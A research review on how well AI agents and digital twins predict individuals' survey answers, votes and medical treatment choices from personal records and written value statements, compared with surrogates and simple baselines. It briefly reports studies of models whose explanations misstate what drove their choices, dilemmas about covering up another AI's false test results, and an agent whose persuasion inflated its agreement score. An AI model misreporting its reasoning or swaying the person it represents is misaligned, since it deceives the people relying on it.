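In Peng and colleagues' study of digital twins, using the full record improved the correlation by about a third over demographics. On the question about feeling a lack of control, it raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. Ranking residents better could help a council decide whom to consult first about a plan, but it is less useful to a resident whose agent has to choose yes or no.

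The twins made these predictions without seeing anyone's answer to the new question. XGBoost needed answers to that question from about 180 other participants to match the twins' correlation, and from about 75 to match their accuracy. For a new ballot measure, using twins could save a town the time and cost of polling 180 residents.

XGBoost also did not do well with 180 people's answers, so the comparison shows only that a twin can replace a modest survey for ranking people, not that either method ranks them accurately.

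### Existing surveys

Most companies and governments don't have two-hour interviews, but many have years of ordinary survey data. Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has followed German residents for 41 years. They compared the twins' predictions with each person's own answers to 183 questions that the models had not seen. One model had the best accuracy, 78.8%, and another had the best correlation across people, 0.590.

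That correlation is three times as high as Peng and colleagues' and was computed in the same direction. It is probably higher because the questions were again closely related, since a panel survey asks about a person's work, household and finances in many ways. If so, a person's old survey answers help a twin a lot in predicting their next answer in the same survey, but may not help as much with a new kind of decision.

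Kinzinger and Hartmann also compared ways of presenting the data. When given all of a person's available answers, all three models they tested predicted more accurately from the original questions and answers than from a narrative summary. Joan might therefore do better to give her agent her old survey answers than a biography that a model wrote from them. Asking the models to reason before answering improved the correlation but not the accuracy.

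Models given only a person's demographics can predict less accurately than much simpler methods. *When Synthetic Users Fail* tested four models on American social attitudes and on a 63-country values survey. It checked predictions for individuals as well as overall distributions, and compared the models with a lookup table that gives the most common answer among people with the same demographics. On the American questions, the models at best tied with the table and did worse than statistical models trained on demographics. On the international questions, they were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the strongest simple method.

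The models were reasonably good at reproducing the overall distribution of answers, but they greatly exaggerated the differences between groups. In one case, political views accounted for about 1.5% of the variation in people's confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the models' answers. Larger models had the same problem. An agent that knows little about Joan except her party might be very confident about her vote only because it exaggerates the differences between parties.

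### Decision models

In September and October 2026, several companies released decision models, which output only a probability for each option instead of text. Given a description of a person and a list of questions, a model returns something like "yes 70%, no 30%" for each question. These models seem well suited to voting agents, because the probabilities could show when an agent is unsure. They are also cheap to run. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) tested fourteen of them on 100 people, with 68 questions per person, for a total of $1.27.

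One study used a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees about work performance, engagement and attitudes to change. The models predicted the answers of 100 of these employees from eleven facts about each person, such as age, position, and how much change their organisation had recently gone through. Averaged over the 100 people, the models' probabilities were fairly close to the real distribution of answers. The models also ranked people about as well as a statistical model trained on the other 163 employees.

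But every decision model predicted individuals' answers less well than a method that gave everyone the same probabilities, based on how often other employees chose each answer. This was mainly because the models' estimates of how people answer on average were wrong, and using each person's profile improved the predictions too little to make up for it. The models' probabilities were also poorly calibrated, meaning they did not match how often the predicted answers were right. An agent that asks Joan for guidance only when it is unsure would need better probabilities than these.

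Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also compared 47 ordinary language models by how well their answers as a group resembled the human data in distributions and in correlations between questions. This comparison did not test predictions for individuals. Newer models did not do better. In five of ten product lines, the latest release scored clearly below an earlier one. The score is a limited guide, because a second group of 100 real employees scored lower than the best models.

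The employees' profiles contained almost nothing about what they valued. Even the statistical model trained on other employees' profiles and answers improved on the fixed probabilities by only 1.0%, so a better language model would probably have gained little from the same eleven facts. Joan's page contains much more about apartments than those profiles did about work.

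## Why does more personal detail add so little?

Digital twins given a person's full survey record were hardly more accurate than those given a short demographic form. There are three likely explanations. People may be too inconsistent for anyone to predict. Their records may lack the information needed to predict their answers to new questions. Or the records may contain that information, but the model may fail to use it. Writing a longer page will help Joan only in the second case, where her agent lacks information.

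Ahn and colleagues looked for the cause in four datasets. Two were Twin-2K-500 and the 19 later studies of the same people. The others were a 2016 American election survey and a collection of 210 social science experiments, from which they used 40 that had played no part in the model's training. They compared each model with the item-mean baseline:

| Dataset | Model's accuracy | Baseline's accuracy | Variation between people that the model explained |
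|---|---|---|---|
| 19 later studies | 75.8% | 76.9% | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | 72.7% | 75.6% | 5.3% |
| Election survey | 75.3% | 76.6% | 10.8% |
| Social science experiments | 71.4% | 73.3% | 1.8% |

The baseline did best every time, although it used no information about the person. The highest figure in the last column came from GPT-3, the oldest model in the study. The election survey included questions about party and ideology, which are probably easy to guess from the rest of a political profile.

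Personal detail helped a little. In the 19 studies, GPT-4.1 explained 0.1% of the variation between people with no personal information, 2.2% with demographics, and 4.4% with the full record. Asking the model to reason first did not raise the full-record figure.

### How much of the problem is inconsistency?

Ahn and colleagues used the questions that Twin-2K-500 repeated about four weeks apart to estimate that 61.2% of the variation between people was stable and 38.8% was noise. The model explained 5.3% of the variation, or about an eleventh of the stable part.

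Most of the stable variation, 54.8 of 61.2 points, was specific to how each person answered particular questions (the person-by-item signal). The other 6.4 points came from people's general tendency to answer high or low. The model recovered about a third of the general tendency but only a tenth of the person-by-item signal. People's own earlier answers, which the model never received, recovered 58%.

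Inconsistency explains why no agent could be close to perfect, but not why these models did so badly. Joan's opinion on a question is probably stable enough to predict if someone has already asked her that question, but she wants an agent mainly for questions nobody has asked her.

### Missing information or poor use of it?

To see how much could be predicted from the records, Ahn and colleagues also analysed them with ridge regression, which combines many facts about a person while limiting the weight of each. For each question, they fitted the regression to some participants' records and answers, then used it to predict the answers of other participants. It explained 15.4% of the variation in answers in Twin-2K-500 and 9.0% in the 19 studies, two to three times as much as the language model.

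Like Park and colleagues' decision trees, the regression had the advantage of learning from other people's answers to the question. Ahn and colleagues therefore use it as a guide to what the records contain rather than as a fair comparison.

Assuming that the regression picked up everything the language model did, the variation in Twin-2K-500 divides roughly like this:

| Part of the variation between people | Share |
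|---|---|
| Noise, which nothing can predict | 39% |
| Explained by the language model | 5% |
| Explained by the regression but not by the language model | 10% |
| Stable, but explained by neither | 46% |

The last row is the largest, which suggests that missing information was a bigger problem than poor use of the available information. But ridge regression only adds up the separate effects of each fact, so a better method might find more in the same records. Ahn and colleagues say their study can't establish whether the records lack the relevant information or the model fails to use it.

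The results also suggest that personal detail helps more when it is relevant to the question. On ten questions about people's own support for policies, the model recovered person-by-item signal worth 13.4% of the variation between people. On 29 other questions, most of them from experiments, it recovered 0.4%. People's answers contained about as much stable signal in both sets, so a difference in consistency does not explain the gap. Facts such as party and income probably reveal more about someone's view of a tax than about how they respond to a probability puzzle.

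This is fairly good news for Joan, who is delegating a vote on a policy, but the model recovered only about a quarter of the signal even on the policy questions.

Training models on people's answers may not help them make better use of records. In the 19 studies, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers made its predictions more varied, raising their spread from 63% of the human spread to 93%. But the person-by-item signal it recovered fell from 4.3% of the variation to 1.7%. Although its predictions differed from the average about as much as people's answers do, it often predicted the unusual answers for the wrong people. In Twin-2K-500, fine-tuning a smaller model reduced the signal from 5.7% to 0.5%.

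One version of the model fine-tuned on the social science experiments explained 7.6% of the variation in the experiments it was trained on but only 0.7% in the others, where an ordinary model without this training explained 1.8%. The training seems to have taught the model about particular experiments but little about how to predict a person's responses in a new one.

### Interviews about a single topic

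A record that covers the right topic should be more useful. *HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with interviews about healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning. It used data from 54 people, who rated their support for each policy and how much various reasons mattered to them. They also said how their views would change in hypothetical situations, such as one where operators kept camera footage for only two days. A chatbot then asked them 8 to 20 questions about their reasoning.

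Models had to infer a person's current beliefs from the interview, for example whether more reliable cameras would make them more or less supportive. They also had to predict the person's ratings in the hypothetical situations. A predicted rating counted as correct if it came within two points on a ten-point scale or one point on a five-point scale.

| Method | Current beliefs | New situations |
|---|---|---|
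| Random guess | 51.9% | 43.1% |
| The most common answer | 65.8% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4o with demographics only | 58.5% | 39.8% |
| GPT-4o with the person's interview on another topic | 58.6% | 44.6% |
| GPT-4o with the person's interview on the same topic | 74.7% | 63.1% |
| The best system for each task | 77.6% | 68.6% |
| The person's own retest | 84.8% | 85.7% |

For current beliefs, the best system closed about 62% of the gap between the accuracy of guessing the most common answer and the rate at which people repeated their own answers two weeks later. For new situations, it closed only 38%. The repeat rates are uncertain because only 13 people took the retest.

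The interviews contained useful personal information. When GPT-4o received someone else's interview on the same topic, its accuracy in new situations fell to 39.3%, about the same as with demographics alone. But the 23-point gain from the right interview overstates how much it helped, because the model did worse than random guessing with demographics alone. With the interview, it was only five points more accurate than always guessing the most common answer.

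An interview on another topic barely helped models predict a person's answers. Li and colleagues conclude that models match a new question to similar passages in the interview rather than build a consistent picture of the person. Another possible explanation is that a person's views on health insurance reveal little about their views on zoning. We can't tell how much of the failure is due to the models without knowing how well human readers would do with the same interviews. Either way, Joan's page needs to discuss housing if she wants it to help with a vote on housing.

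Longer interviews did not reliably help either. Using the whole interview instead of only five questions and answers raised accuracy on current beliefs by about five points, though this could be due to chance. In new situations, accuracy never changed by more than one point. The length of the interview made no difference in 43% of cases (each case was one person on one topic).

Whether the interview included the person's main reasons mattered more. Removing or moving the most informative answers hurt predictions more than replacing later, less informative ones with unrelated text. On two of the topics, longer interviews also made a model more confident in its wrong predictions. Joan might do well to put the reasons that usually decide her vote first and leave out how she came to hold them.

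Models were especially bad at predicting whether someone would change their mind, and tended to predict that people would keep their existing views. On healthcare, GPT-4o was right only 49% of the time about whether a person's view would change. When it did detect a change, it got the direction right 89% of the time.

Suppose the council promises to reserve half of the new apartments for young families. An agent could easily infer from Joan's page that this would make her more supportive, but it would have much more trouble judging whether it would outweigh her distrust of developers. People often write down what matters to them without saying how much of it would change their decision. Joan could add a few limits to her page, for example that she would vote against any housing plan that ended her bus route.

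All of these answers were self-reports about hypothetical situations, so the study doesn't show how well models predict what people do when a policy actually changes.

### Models that endorse one value and choose another

A page with the right information helps only if it influences the model's choice. Several studies have found that language models, like people, endorse values in general terms and then make choices that conflict with them.

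Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, asked seven models whether they agreed with 56 values in settings that covered 12 countries and 11 topics, such as work and religion. Separately, the models chose between an action that expressed each value and one that went against it. Between 14% and 19% of the choices conflicted with the same model's answer about that value. For instance, a model rejected "social power" as a value at work in India but chose to make decisions for the team and enforce its deadlines.

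However, most choices did match the stated values. If a model had agreed with a random three-quarters of the values and independently chosen a random three-quarters of the actions that expressed them, about 38% of the pairs would have conflicted.

Models do worse when values compete. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ranked 16 values for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet by asking each model which value in every pair was more important. They then made a second ranking from the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas, such as whether to hide another AI's false test results so that promising medical trials could continue. For both models, privacy came 14th in the first ranking and first in the second.

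The correlation between the models' stated value rankings and the rankings inferred from their choices was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude. With only 16 values, neither figure is clearly different from zero, so the stated rankings were practically useless for predicting the models' choices. The choices were more consistent across settings than the statements were across wordings.

Small changes in a situation can also alter a model's choice. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compared answers to 23 general questions with choices in related situations. The share of answers that followed a given principle changed by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

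Some of those changes may be reasonable. One general question was whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and one of the related situations involved sacrificing two. A person could approve of the first and reject the second without contradicting themselves. Another question was whether people in general care more about looks than money when choosing a partner, while in the related situations the model chose a partner for a particular character.

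### The effect of the answer options

The size of the gap also depends on which answers the models are allowed to give. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 16 values on 24 models. When models had to pick one value from each pair, the match between their stated values and their choices in the dilemmas varied widely. When they could also answer "depends" or "equal preference" in the value comparisons, but still had to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation for one large Llama model rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7.

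The extra options probably helped because they removed comparisons in which the model had no firm priority. But when models could answer "depends" in the dilemmas, many did so most of the time. That left too few choices for a reliable ranking, and the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. A model that answers yes or no on any measure may therefore have no stable basis for many of its answers.

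Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by giving each model its own stated ranking of values before presenting the dilemmas. A few small models improved modestly, but many did worse, and the Claude models did so consistently. In an earlier study they cite, putting the values in the prompt improved the match by about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six.

None of these experiments tested a value document written by a person. In most of them, the model stated its values in one session and made its choices in another, with no reminder of what it had said. Joan's agent, by contrast, receives her page every time it votes.

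The experiment that gave models their own ranking of 16 abstract values comes closest to Joan's situation, but that ranking is very different from her page about housing and buses. Many of the dilemmas also involved deception or power-seeking by AI systems, where a model's safety training may strongly influence its choices. Written instructions can work, since they raised the match rate by six points in the lottery experiment. We therefore can't estimate from these studies how often an agent would go against Joan's page. They are still a reason for her to name a few priorities and describe how she would decide in particular cases.

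Joan might check the agent by asking it to explain each vote, but the explanation may not identify what influenced the vote most. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two options described by four attributes, such as the safety and effectiveness of a drug. A simple formula fitted to a model's past choices predicted 80.4% of its new ones. But the attribute the model named as most important matched the most important attribute in the formula only 61.0% of the time.

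The formula was usually the better guide. When the two disagreed, removing the attribute identified by the formula changed the model's choice 59% of the time, compared with 36% for the attribute the model had named. They disagreed much less often when one attribute clearly outweighed the others. Joan could check whether her agent gives developers too much weight by changing that sentence on her page and seeing whether the vote changes.

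Using agents from several companies might not cancel out the models' own leanings. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) let 20 models from ten providers choose between tasks that they then had to perform, and found that the models had similar preferences. Models that prefer similar tasks may not have similar views on housing policy, but if they also share a political leaning, a town's agents could all make the same mistake.

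### Political skew in descriptions written by models

Extra detail can make predictions worse if a model invents it. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used six models to create about a million personas of imaginary Americans. The simplest personas contained only census facts such as age, sex, race and state. In the second version, a model added facts such as income and occupation, and the third version also included political views and leisure interests. In the fourth, the model wrote a free-form description of the person.

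The researchers then had models predict how these imaginary people would vote in presidential elections. The predictions were most realistic when the descriptions contained only census facts. The more of the description a model had written, the further left the predicted votes moved. With the most freely written personas, one model predicted that the Democrats would win every state in 2024. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections also leaned left, even though the models had probably seen the real results in training.

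The skew also appeared outside elections. Personas with more model-written detail were more likely to choose an expensive, environmentally friendly car over a cheaper one, and to prefer *La La Land* to *Transformers*. *The Personality Trap* (2026) found a similar political pattern, in which several models wrote more progressive personas when given questionnaire answers that indicated extreme personality traits.

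The election experiment varied how much of each persona description a model had invented. *Digital Twins* (2025), a summary by the Columbia University lab DAPLab, is therefore too broad in attributing the skew to "richer persona descriptions". Descriptions based on real people may not cause the same skew. The agents that Park and colleagues built from interviews and survey answers showed almost no political lean.

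More detail can still change a model's answers a lot. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that longer persona descriptions usually pushed larger models further from their default position on political tests. This shift improves predictions only if it brings the answers closer to the person's own views.

If Joan asks a model to turn a few notes into a full page, it might expand "I want young families to be able to afford to live here" into a paragraph about diversity and sustainable growth. She may like how it sounds and approve it, even though she has never based a vote on either. Before she signs, she should check each sentence against something she has said or done, and delete any that the model added.

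## What do patients' written wishes show about predicting decisions?

People were writing value documents for doctors and relatives long before they wrote them for AI agents. In an advance directive, someone says how they want to be treated if they become too ill to decide. They may list treatments they would accept or refuse, describe what matters to them, or name a surrogate to decide for them. The surrogate's usual task is substituted judgment, which means deciding as the patient would have. Joan's agent has the same task when she tells it to vote as she would.

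Researchers test surrogates much as they test agents. A patient who can still decide reads about several possible illnesses, such as a coma with little chance of recovery, and says which treatments they would want in each. The surrogate then predicts the patient's answers, and the researchers count the matches.

### How well surrogates predict

In 2006, David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler reviewed 16 such studies and found that surrogates were right in about 68% of cases. When the only options are to accept or refuse a treatment, random guessing would be right half the time.

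*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) found similar results in later studies of surrogates for people who had dementia or imagined having it. The surrogates' median accuracy was 71%, and the middle half of the results fell between 64% and 75%. Results ranged from 33% to 100%, but both extremes came from one study of 14 pairs. In that study, all eight surrogates who watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with two of the six who only heard a description.

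Surrogates make systematic mistakes. Angela Fagerlin and colleagues (2001), among others, found that surrogates' predictions matched their own wishes more closely than the patient's. Clayton and colleagues describe a study of 267 pairs in which surrogates generally knew which values were important to the patient but underestimated the importance of 16 of the 24 values. Joan's daughter may know that her mother cares about both buses and young families, but misjudge which would decide Joan's vote.

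### A trial of written directives

In *Advance directives as acts of communication*, Ditto and colleagues (2001) tested whether a written directive helps surrogates predict a patient's wishes. They studied 401 outpatients aged 65 or older and the surrogates these patients had chosen, 62% of whom were spouses and 29% the patients' children. Each surrogate made 36 predictions, covering the patient's wishes about four life-sustaining treatments in each of nine illness scenarios.

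The researchers assigned the pairs at random to five groups:

| Group | What the patient wrote | Did the pair discuss it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No directive for the surrogate to read | No |
| 2 | A directive about treatment in particular scenarios | No |
| 3 | A directive about treatment in particular scenarios | Yes |
| 4 | A directive about the patient's values | No |
| 5 | A directive about the patient's values | Yes |

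Surrogates in groups 2 to 5 read the patient's directive before making their predictions, but none of these groups predicted significantly better than group 1 in any scenario or for any treatment. This was true whether the directive described the patient's values or their wishes about specific treatments, and whether or not the surrogates discussed it.

With about 80 pairs in each group, the trial would usually have detected a seven-point gain in accuracy but could easily have missed a gain of two or three points. This estimate assumes that individual accuracy varied about as much as in a later study of married couples, where the standard deviation was about 16 percentage points.

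Among pairs in which the patient had no earlier directive, discussion did increase the surrogates' sense that they understood the patient, and it made the pairs more comfortable. If Joan feels understood after talking her page through with her agent, her feeling is weak evidence that the agent will vote as she would.

Some studies without random assignment are more encouraging. In one with 300 pairs, the odds of a correct prediction were 1.89 times as high when the patient had spoken in detail with the surrogate about end-of-life care. That would raise a 60% chance of being right to about 74%. But families who talk about death may already understand each other better. A survey of 2,750 pairs found that no kind of advance planning was associated with fewer errors. The randomised trial deserves more weight than either study because surrogates were randomly chosen to receive a directive.

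The trial is a limited guide to AI agents because its surrogates had often known the patient for decades, and the directive may have repeated things they already knew. A model has no information about Joan before it is given her page, so the page can add more. The instructions in the lottery experiment did improve a model's predictions.

### The most common wish

*Modal Preferences Predict Elderly Patients' Life-sustaining Treatment Choices* (Smucker, Houts and colleagues, 2000) compared surrogates with a much simpler method, which predicted whatever most patients wanted for each question. The study also involved 401 outpatients, the same four treatments and nine scenarios, and several of the same researchers. Surrogates averaged about 75% accuracy and were no more accurate than the simpler method.

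A rule that predicts the same answer for every patient matched patients' wishes as well as a husband, wife or child did. This rule is the medical version of the item-mean baseline. When a patient and a surrogate agree, it may simply be because both want what most people want. The rule's performance revealed this problem two decades before researchers found it in digital twins.

Renate Houts and colleagues repeated the comparison two years later, and this time the common-wish method predicted more accurately than the surrogates did. Adding facts such as the patient's sex and age did not change its advantage.

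This doesn't justify treating every patient alike, because the rule is always wrong about patients in the minority, whereas a surrogate might know that a particular patient wants something unusual. Smucker and colleagues suggested using the rule as an aid, for example when a patient has no directive or a vague one.

### Predictors built for one patient

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a tool called the patient preference predictor. It would use surveys to find how treatment wishes vary with characteristics such as age and sex, then predict what a patient with those characteristics would want. Critics objected that a decision about someone's life should rest on that person's own values rather than on what similar people tend to choose.

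In response, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed a version for individuals, often called the P4, in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. A developer would fine-tune a language model on material such as the patient's emails, blog posts, medical records or answers to questions about treatment. If the patient lost the ability to decide, doctors and relatives could ask the model what the patient would have wanted. They would treat its answer as one piece of evidence and still make the decision themselves.

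The idea has been discussed more than it has been tested. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues had not finished their own prototype when they wrote *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026). They cite a similar tool from another team, which includes two of their critics. That tool used somewhat different methods and was up to 70.6% accurate, about the same as a typical surrogate.

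Earp and colleagues also cite the agents that Park and colleagues built from interviews, and argue that a medical version with "something like 85% accuracy" would do much better than most surrogates. But the 85% is measured relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers when retested, while the surrogates' 68% is the share of their predictions that were correct. In the latest revision of Park and colleagues' paper, the interview-based agents matched 69.4% of people's answers, so most of their apparent lead over surrogates comes from the choice of measure. Even 69.4% and 68% are hard to compare, because the survey questions had more options than a choice to accept or refuse treatment.

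### Agents that patients train

In workshops for *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, 15 people trained an agent to make resuscitation decisions for them. They told it which daily activities and goals of care mattered to them, and rated how much pain and cost they would accept for a longer life. Then, in each of five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness, they made their own choice, read the agent's recommendation and reasoning, and said whether they agreed.

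The agent and the person agreed in 65 of 75 cases (86.7%). NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a page about a project to develop such a tool in Singapore, cites this as the result of an early prototype. In nine of the 65 cases, however, the agent had recommended the opposite of what the person had just chosen, and the person then changed their mind. The agent therefore matched people's earlier choices in only 56 cases (75%).

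That is only slightly better than a rule that ignores the individual. Giving everyone the most common answer in each scenario would have matched 53 of the 75 recorded choices (71%), three fewer than the agent matched using personal information. The rule's score is slightly inflated because its answers come from the same choices it is predicting.

The nine changes of mind make agreement a poor measure of prediction, because an agent can raise its score by being persuasive. If Joan reads her agent's case for the apartments before deciding how she would vote, she can't tell from her agreement whether the agent predicted her vote or changed it. The nine changes may still have been sensible, since a person who has thought about resuscitation for five minutes can learn something from a reasoned reply.

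### Learning from sample treatment choices

A predictor can also learn from choices between treatments, without any written statement of values. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, sample choices and asked it to predict new ones. Each question offered two treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of living a long time, limits on health and cost to the patient. The 50 patients were synthetic, and the researchers generated them from the answers of real people who had had cancer.

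With 28 of a patient's choices as examples, GPT-4 correctly predicted 70.5% of 20 new ones, compared with 69.9% when the 28 were picked at random. In a separate test, accuracy was 53% with five examples, barely better than guessing, and 64% with ten, after which it levelled off. In the lottery experiment, however, two well-chosen examples were as useful as a person's instructions. GPT-4 may have needed more examples because the treatments differ in four ways, which leaves more to work out, and because it is a much weaker model than the one in that experiment.

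GPT-4 did better when the two treatments differed more obviously, which is also when patients are most likely to agree. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, by the same team, describes the earlier data as homogeneous and says it remained unclear whether models could predict choices that reflect differences between individuals. GPT-4's 70% is close to the surrogates' score, but it may have reached that mostly by working out what these patients had in common.

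Where people differ, sample choices may contain information that a language model fails to use. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave language models 20 of a person's decisions about which of two patients should receive a kidney. The examples did little or nothing to consistently improve the models' predictions of that person's other decisions. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 examples correctly predicted 82% of decisions when people had to choose one patient.

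For these decisions, the language models did not use information that was available to them. An agent with a record of Joan's choices might do well to fit a simple statistical model to them and use the language model only to read her page. That works only when the choices share a fixed set of features, as the kidney decisions do but Joan's petition and her next ballot do not.

### Models that acknowledge a patient's values

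Doctors may also ask a model for advice and tell it what the patient values. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) measured how much such statements change the advice. Basu used two cases based on real medical notes, one about cancer and one about chest discomfort, and ran each with no stated preference, then with 12 statements, such as that the patient cared more about quality of life than length of life. Four models recommended a treatment and rated how aggressive it was from 1 to 5.

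| Model | Rating with no stated preference | Average change after a statement | Changes in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 | 63% |

(The last column covers only the eight statements that clearly called for more or less aggressive treatment.)

Every response from every model acknowledged the patient's values, but stating those values changed the advice by an average of only 13% to 27% of the largest possible change. When no preference was stated, GPT-5.2 and the two most cautious models differed by 1.5 points. On average, choosing a different model could therefore change the advice more than telling the model what the patient wanted.

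Asking GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values before reasoning made it slightly less responsive to them. Making it score each treatment against several criteria, including the patient's values, helped a little, though the gain could be due to chance.

A small change in the advice can be right. If one treatment is clearly better medically, a patient's liking for natural remedies should not alter the advice much. Some statements were about control over decisions or the burden of treatment, which may affect the number of options or the complexity of the treatment more than its aggressiveness. Basu tested only two cases, let the models rate their own advice, and had no real patient's choice to compare it with, so we can't tell from the study how much the advice should have changed. The study still gives Joan a reason to ignore a sentence like "because you care about young families" in her agent's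 explanation.

### Unnecessary or unhelpful?

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the personalised predictor would be a poor tool even if developers could build it. The P4 is supposed to predict accurately and to base its predictions on the patient's own values. Marchegiani says this leads to a dilemma:

1. Suppose the patient's emails and messages contain evidence about the decision. Then relatives and doctors can read that evidence, so they don't need the model. Fine-tuning also strips away when the patient said something, to whom, and whether it was a joke.
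2. Suppose they contain no such evidence. Then the model falls back on patterns from the general population. Its answer may happen to be right, but it doesn't come from the patient's values, and it sounds as if it did.

Marchegiani gives the example of Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and would be paralysed if she survived. If Alice wrote to a friend last month that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralysed, her family should see that message. But the model will still produce an answer even if she never wrote anything relevant.

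Alice's decision is hardest to predict when her messages conflict. She might have repeated for years her church's teaching that withdrawing life support is a sin, but recently told one friend that she had doubts. A model fine-tuned on her messages would probably reproduce the view she expressed most often, even if she was abandoning it.

Marchegiani proposes a "patient preference retriever" instead. It would search the patient's records and show relevant passages word for word, with dates and sources, grouped by whether they support or oppose the treatment. The family and doctors would then interpret them.

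Earp and colleagues finished their paper before Marchegiani's came out, but their replies to other critics are relevant to both halves of the dilemma. They argue that the model should be compared with human surrogates, who often predict badly, and that some patients have no surrogate. They regard a model's tendency to fall back on general patterns as a technical fault that developers can reduce by changing how they fine-tune it. They suggest that the model could give reasons for people to check, such as an email in which the patient said he would never want to live in a certain state.

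The first half of the dilemma depends on people interpreting the evidence well when they have it. The directive trial is evidence against this, since surrogates who had the patient's own document predicted no better than those who didn't. Dated messages might be more useful than a directive, but Marchegiani does not test the retriever and says others would need to.

Most personal evidence also suggests an answer without clearly stating it. In Park and colleagues' interviews, for example, participants more often gave a basis for inferring an answer than stated one outright. A person or a system has to make those inferences, and even the retriever makes some. In Marchegiani's sample output, it lists Alice's remark that faith is a big part of who she is as evidence that she wanted treatment. That is a prediction about what her faith meant to her, and it might be wrong given her recent doubts.

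The second half is right that a prediction without personal evidence can mislead, but "unhelpful" is too strong if accuracy is what matters. Guessing the most common wish, with no personal evidence, predicted patients' choices as well as their families did. Marchegiani accepts in a note that the P4's accuracy is an open question, but thinks it would have to be much more accurate than the retriever to make up for being less transparent. Patients could state in a directive how much accuracy they would give up for transparency.

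The reply from Earp and colleagues about reasons has its own weakness, because a fine-tuned model can describe an email the patient never sent. To check, software would have to find the original, as Marchegiani's retriever does. Even a real email might not have produced the prediction, because the reasons models generate often differ from what determines their outputs.

Their strongest reply concerns patients who have nobody to speak for them. Someone still has to weigh a list of quotations, and for a patient without family that may be a doctor who has never spoken to the patient. A prediction as accurate as a typical relative's would be a real improvement in such cases.

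One system could combine both tools. It could retrieve the passages, show them, and then offer a prediction with a probability, or report that it found nothing relevant. A trial could give some surrogates the passages, some the prediction, some both and some neither. If surrogates did as well with the passages alone as with both, Marchegiani would be right that the prediction is unnecessary.

Marchegiani considers advance directives the best option where they exist. Earp and colleagues reply that too few people write them despite decades of effort, and cite a review that found no evidence that advance planning made care more likely to match patients' goals. They also mention using the P4 to draft a directive while the patient can still correct it. This use avoids much of the dispute.

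### Testing against choices nobody has had to make

Nearly all of these accuracy figures come from hypothetical choices. For example, an outpatient imagines being in a coma, and the surrogate or model predicts what the patient imagines wanting. Earp and colleagues explain that real cases offer no clear answer to check predictions against, because the patient can't say what they want and may have left no record of it. Only patients who recover can be asked later, and the illness may have changed their views.

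An accurate predictor of questionnaire answers could still be wrong about what patients would want when they are ill, because healthy people may misjudge what an illness would be like and their wishes may change before it comes. Earp and colleagues suggest studying people who are close to losing the ability to decide. Researchers would compare predictions from older data with what these people say shortly before losing that ability and, if they recover, afterwards.

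The two sides also disagree about what a predictor should predict. Marchegiani defines accuracy as closeness to what the patient would have chosen. Earp and colleagues want the choice that best fits the patient's deeper values. They give the example of a patient who would have refused drugs through a drip because of a morbid fear of needles. An accurate predictor in Marchegiani's sense would predict the refusal, while theirs would choose the drip. Scoring that choice against the patient's own answers would mark it as a mistake, so Earp and colleagues would need another way to show that it was right.

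Joan's votes are much easier to test, because she can still say how she would have voted.

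## How does a statement of values go out of date?

Suppose Joan wrote her statement of values in January, and by October her agent often votes differently than she would. This could have four causes, and rewriting the statement would fix only some of them.

Joan may just be inconsistent. On a close question, she might say yes on Monday and no on Thursday for no reason. Or her values may have changed, so that she now cares more about a quiet street than about young families. Her circumstances may also have changed while her values stayed the same. Her page says that the council rushes things, but if voters have since replaced the council, that sentence describes people who no longer run the town. Finally, the page may still be accurate, but the agent has lost track of it or misapplies it.

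People call all of these drift, but inconsistency affects a statement written yesterday as much as one written five years ago. Most studies of how people's answers change measure inconsistency and real change together, so the two need to be separated in their figures.

### Answers that change within days

Moral judgments can change in about a week even when the question stays the same. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people whether someone should sacrifice one life to save five in each of six situations, then asked them again six to eight days later. On a seven-point scale, 49% of the ratings changed and 14% crossed the midpoint. Some of these changes may have been reasonable, since a person can think of a good argument in the meantime.

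Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, repeating the same questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. When nearly everyone agreed on the answer, individuals gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time. On the three questions that divided participants in the larger of the two studies, people departed from their usual answer 12% to 14% of the time. Only 5 of the 52 people gave the same answer every time to all six repeated questions.

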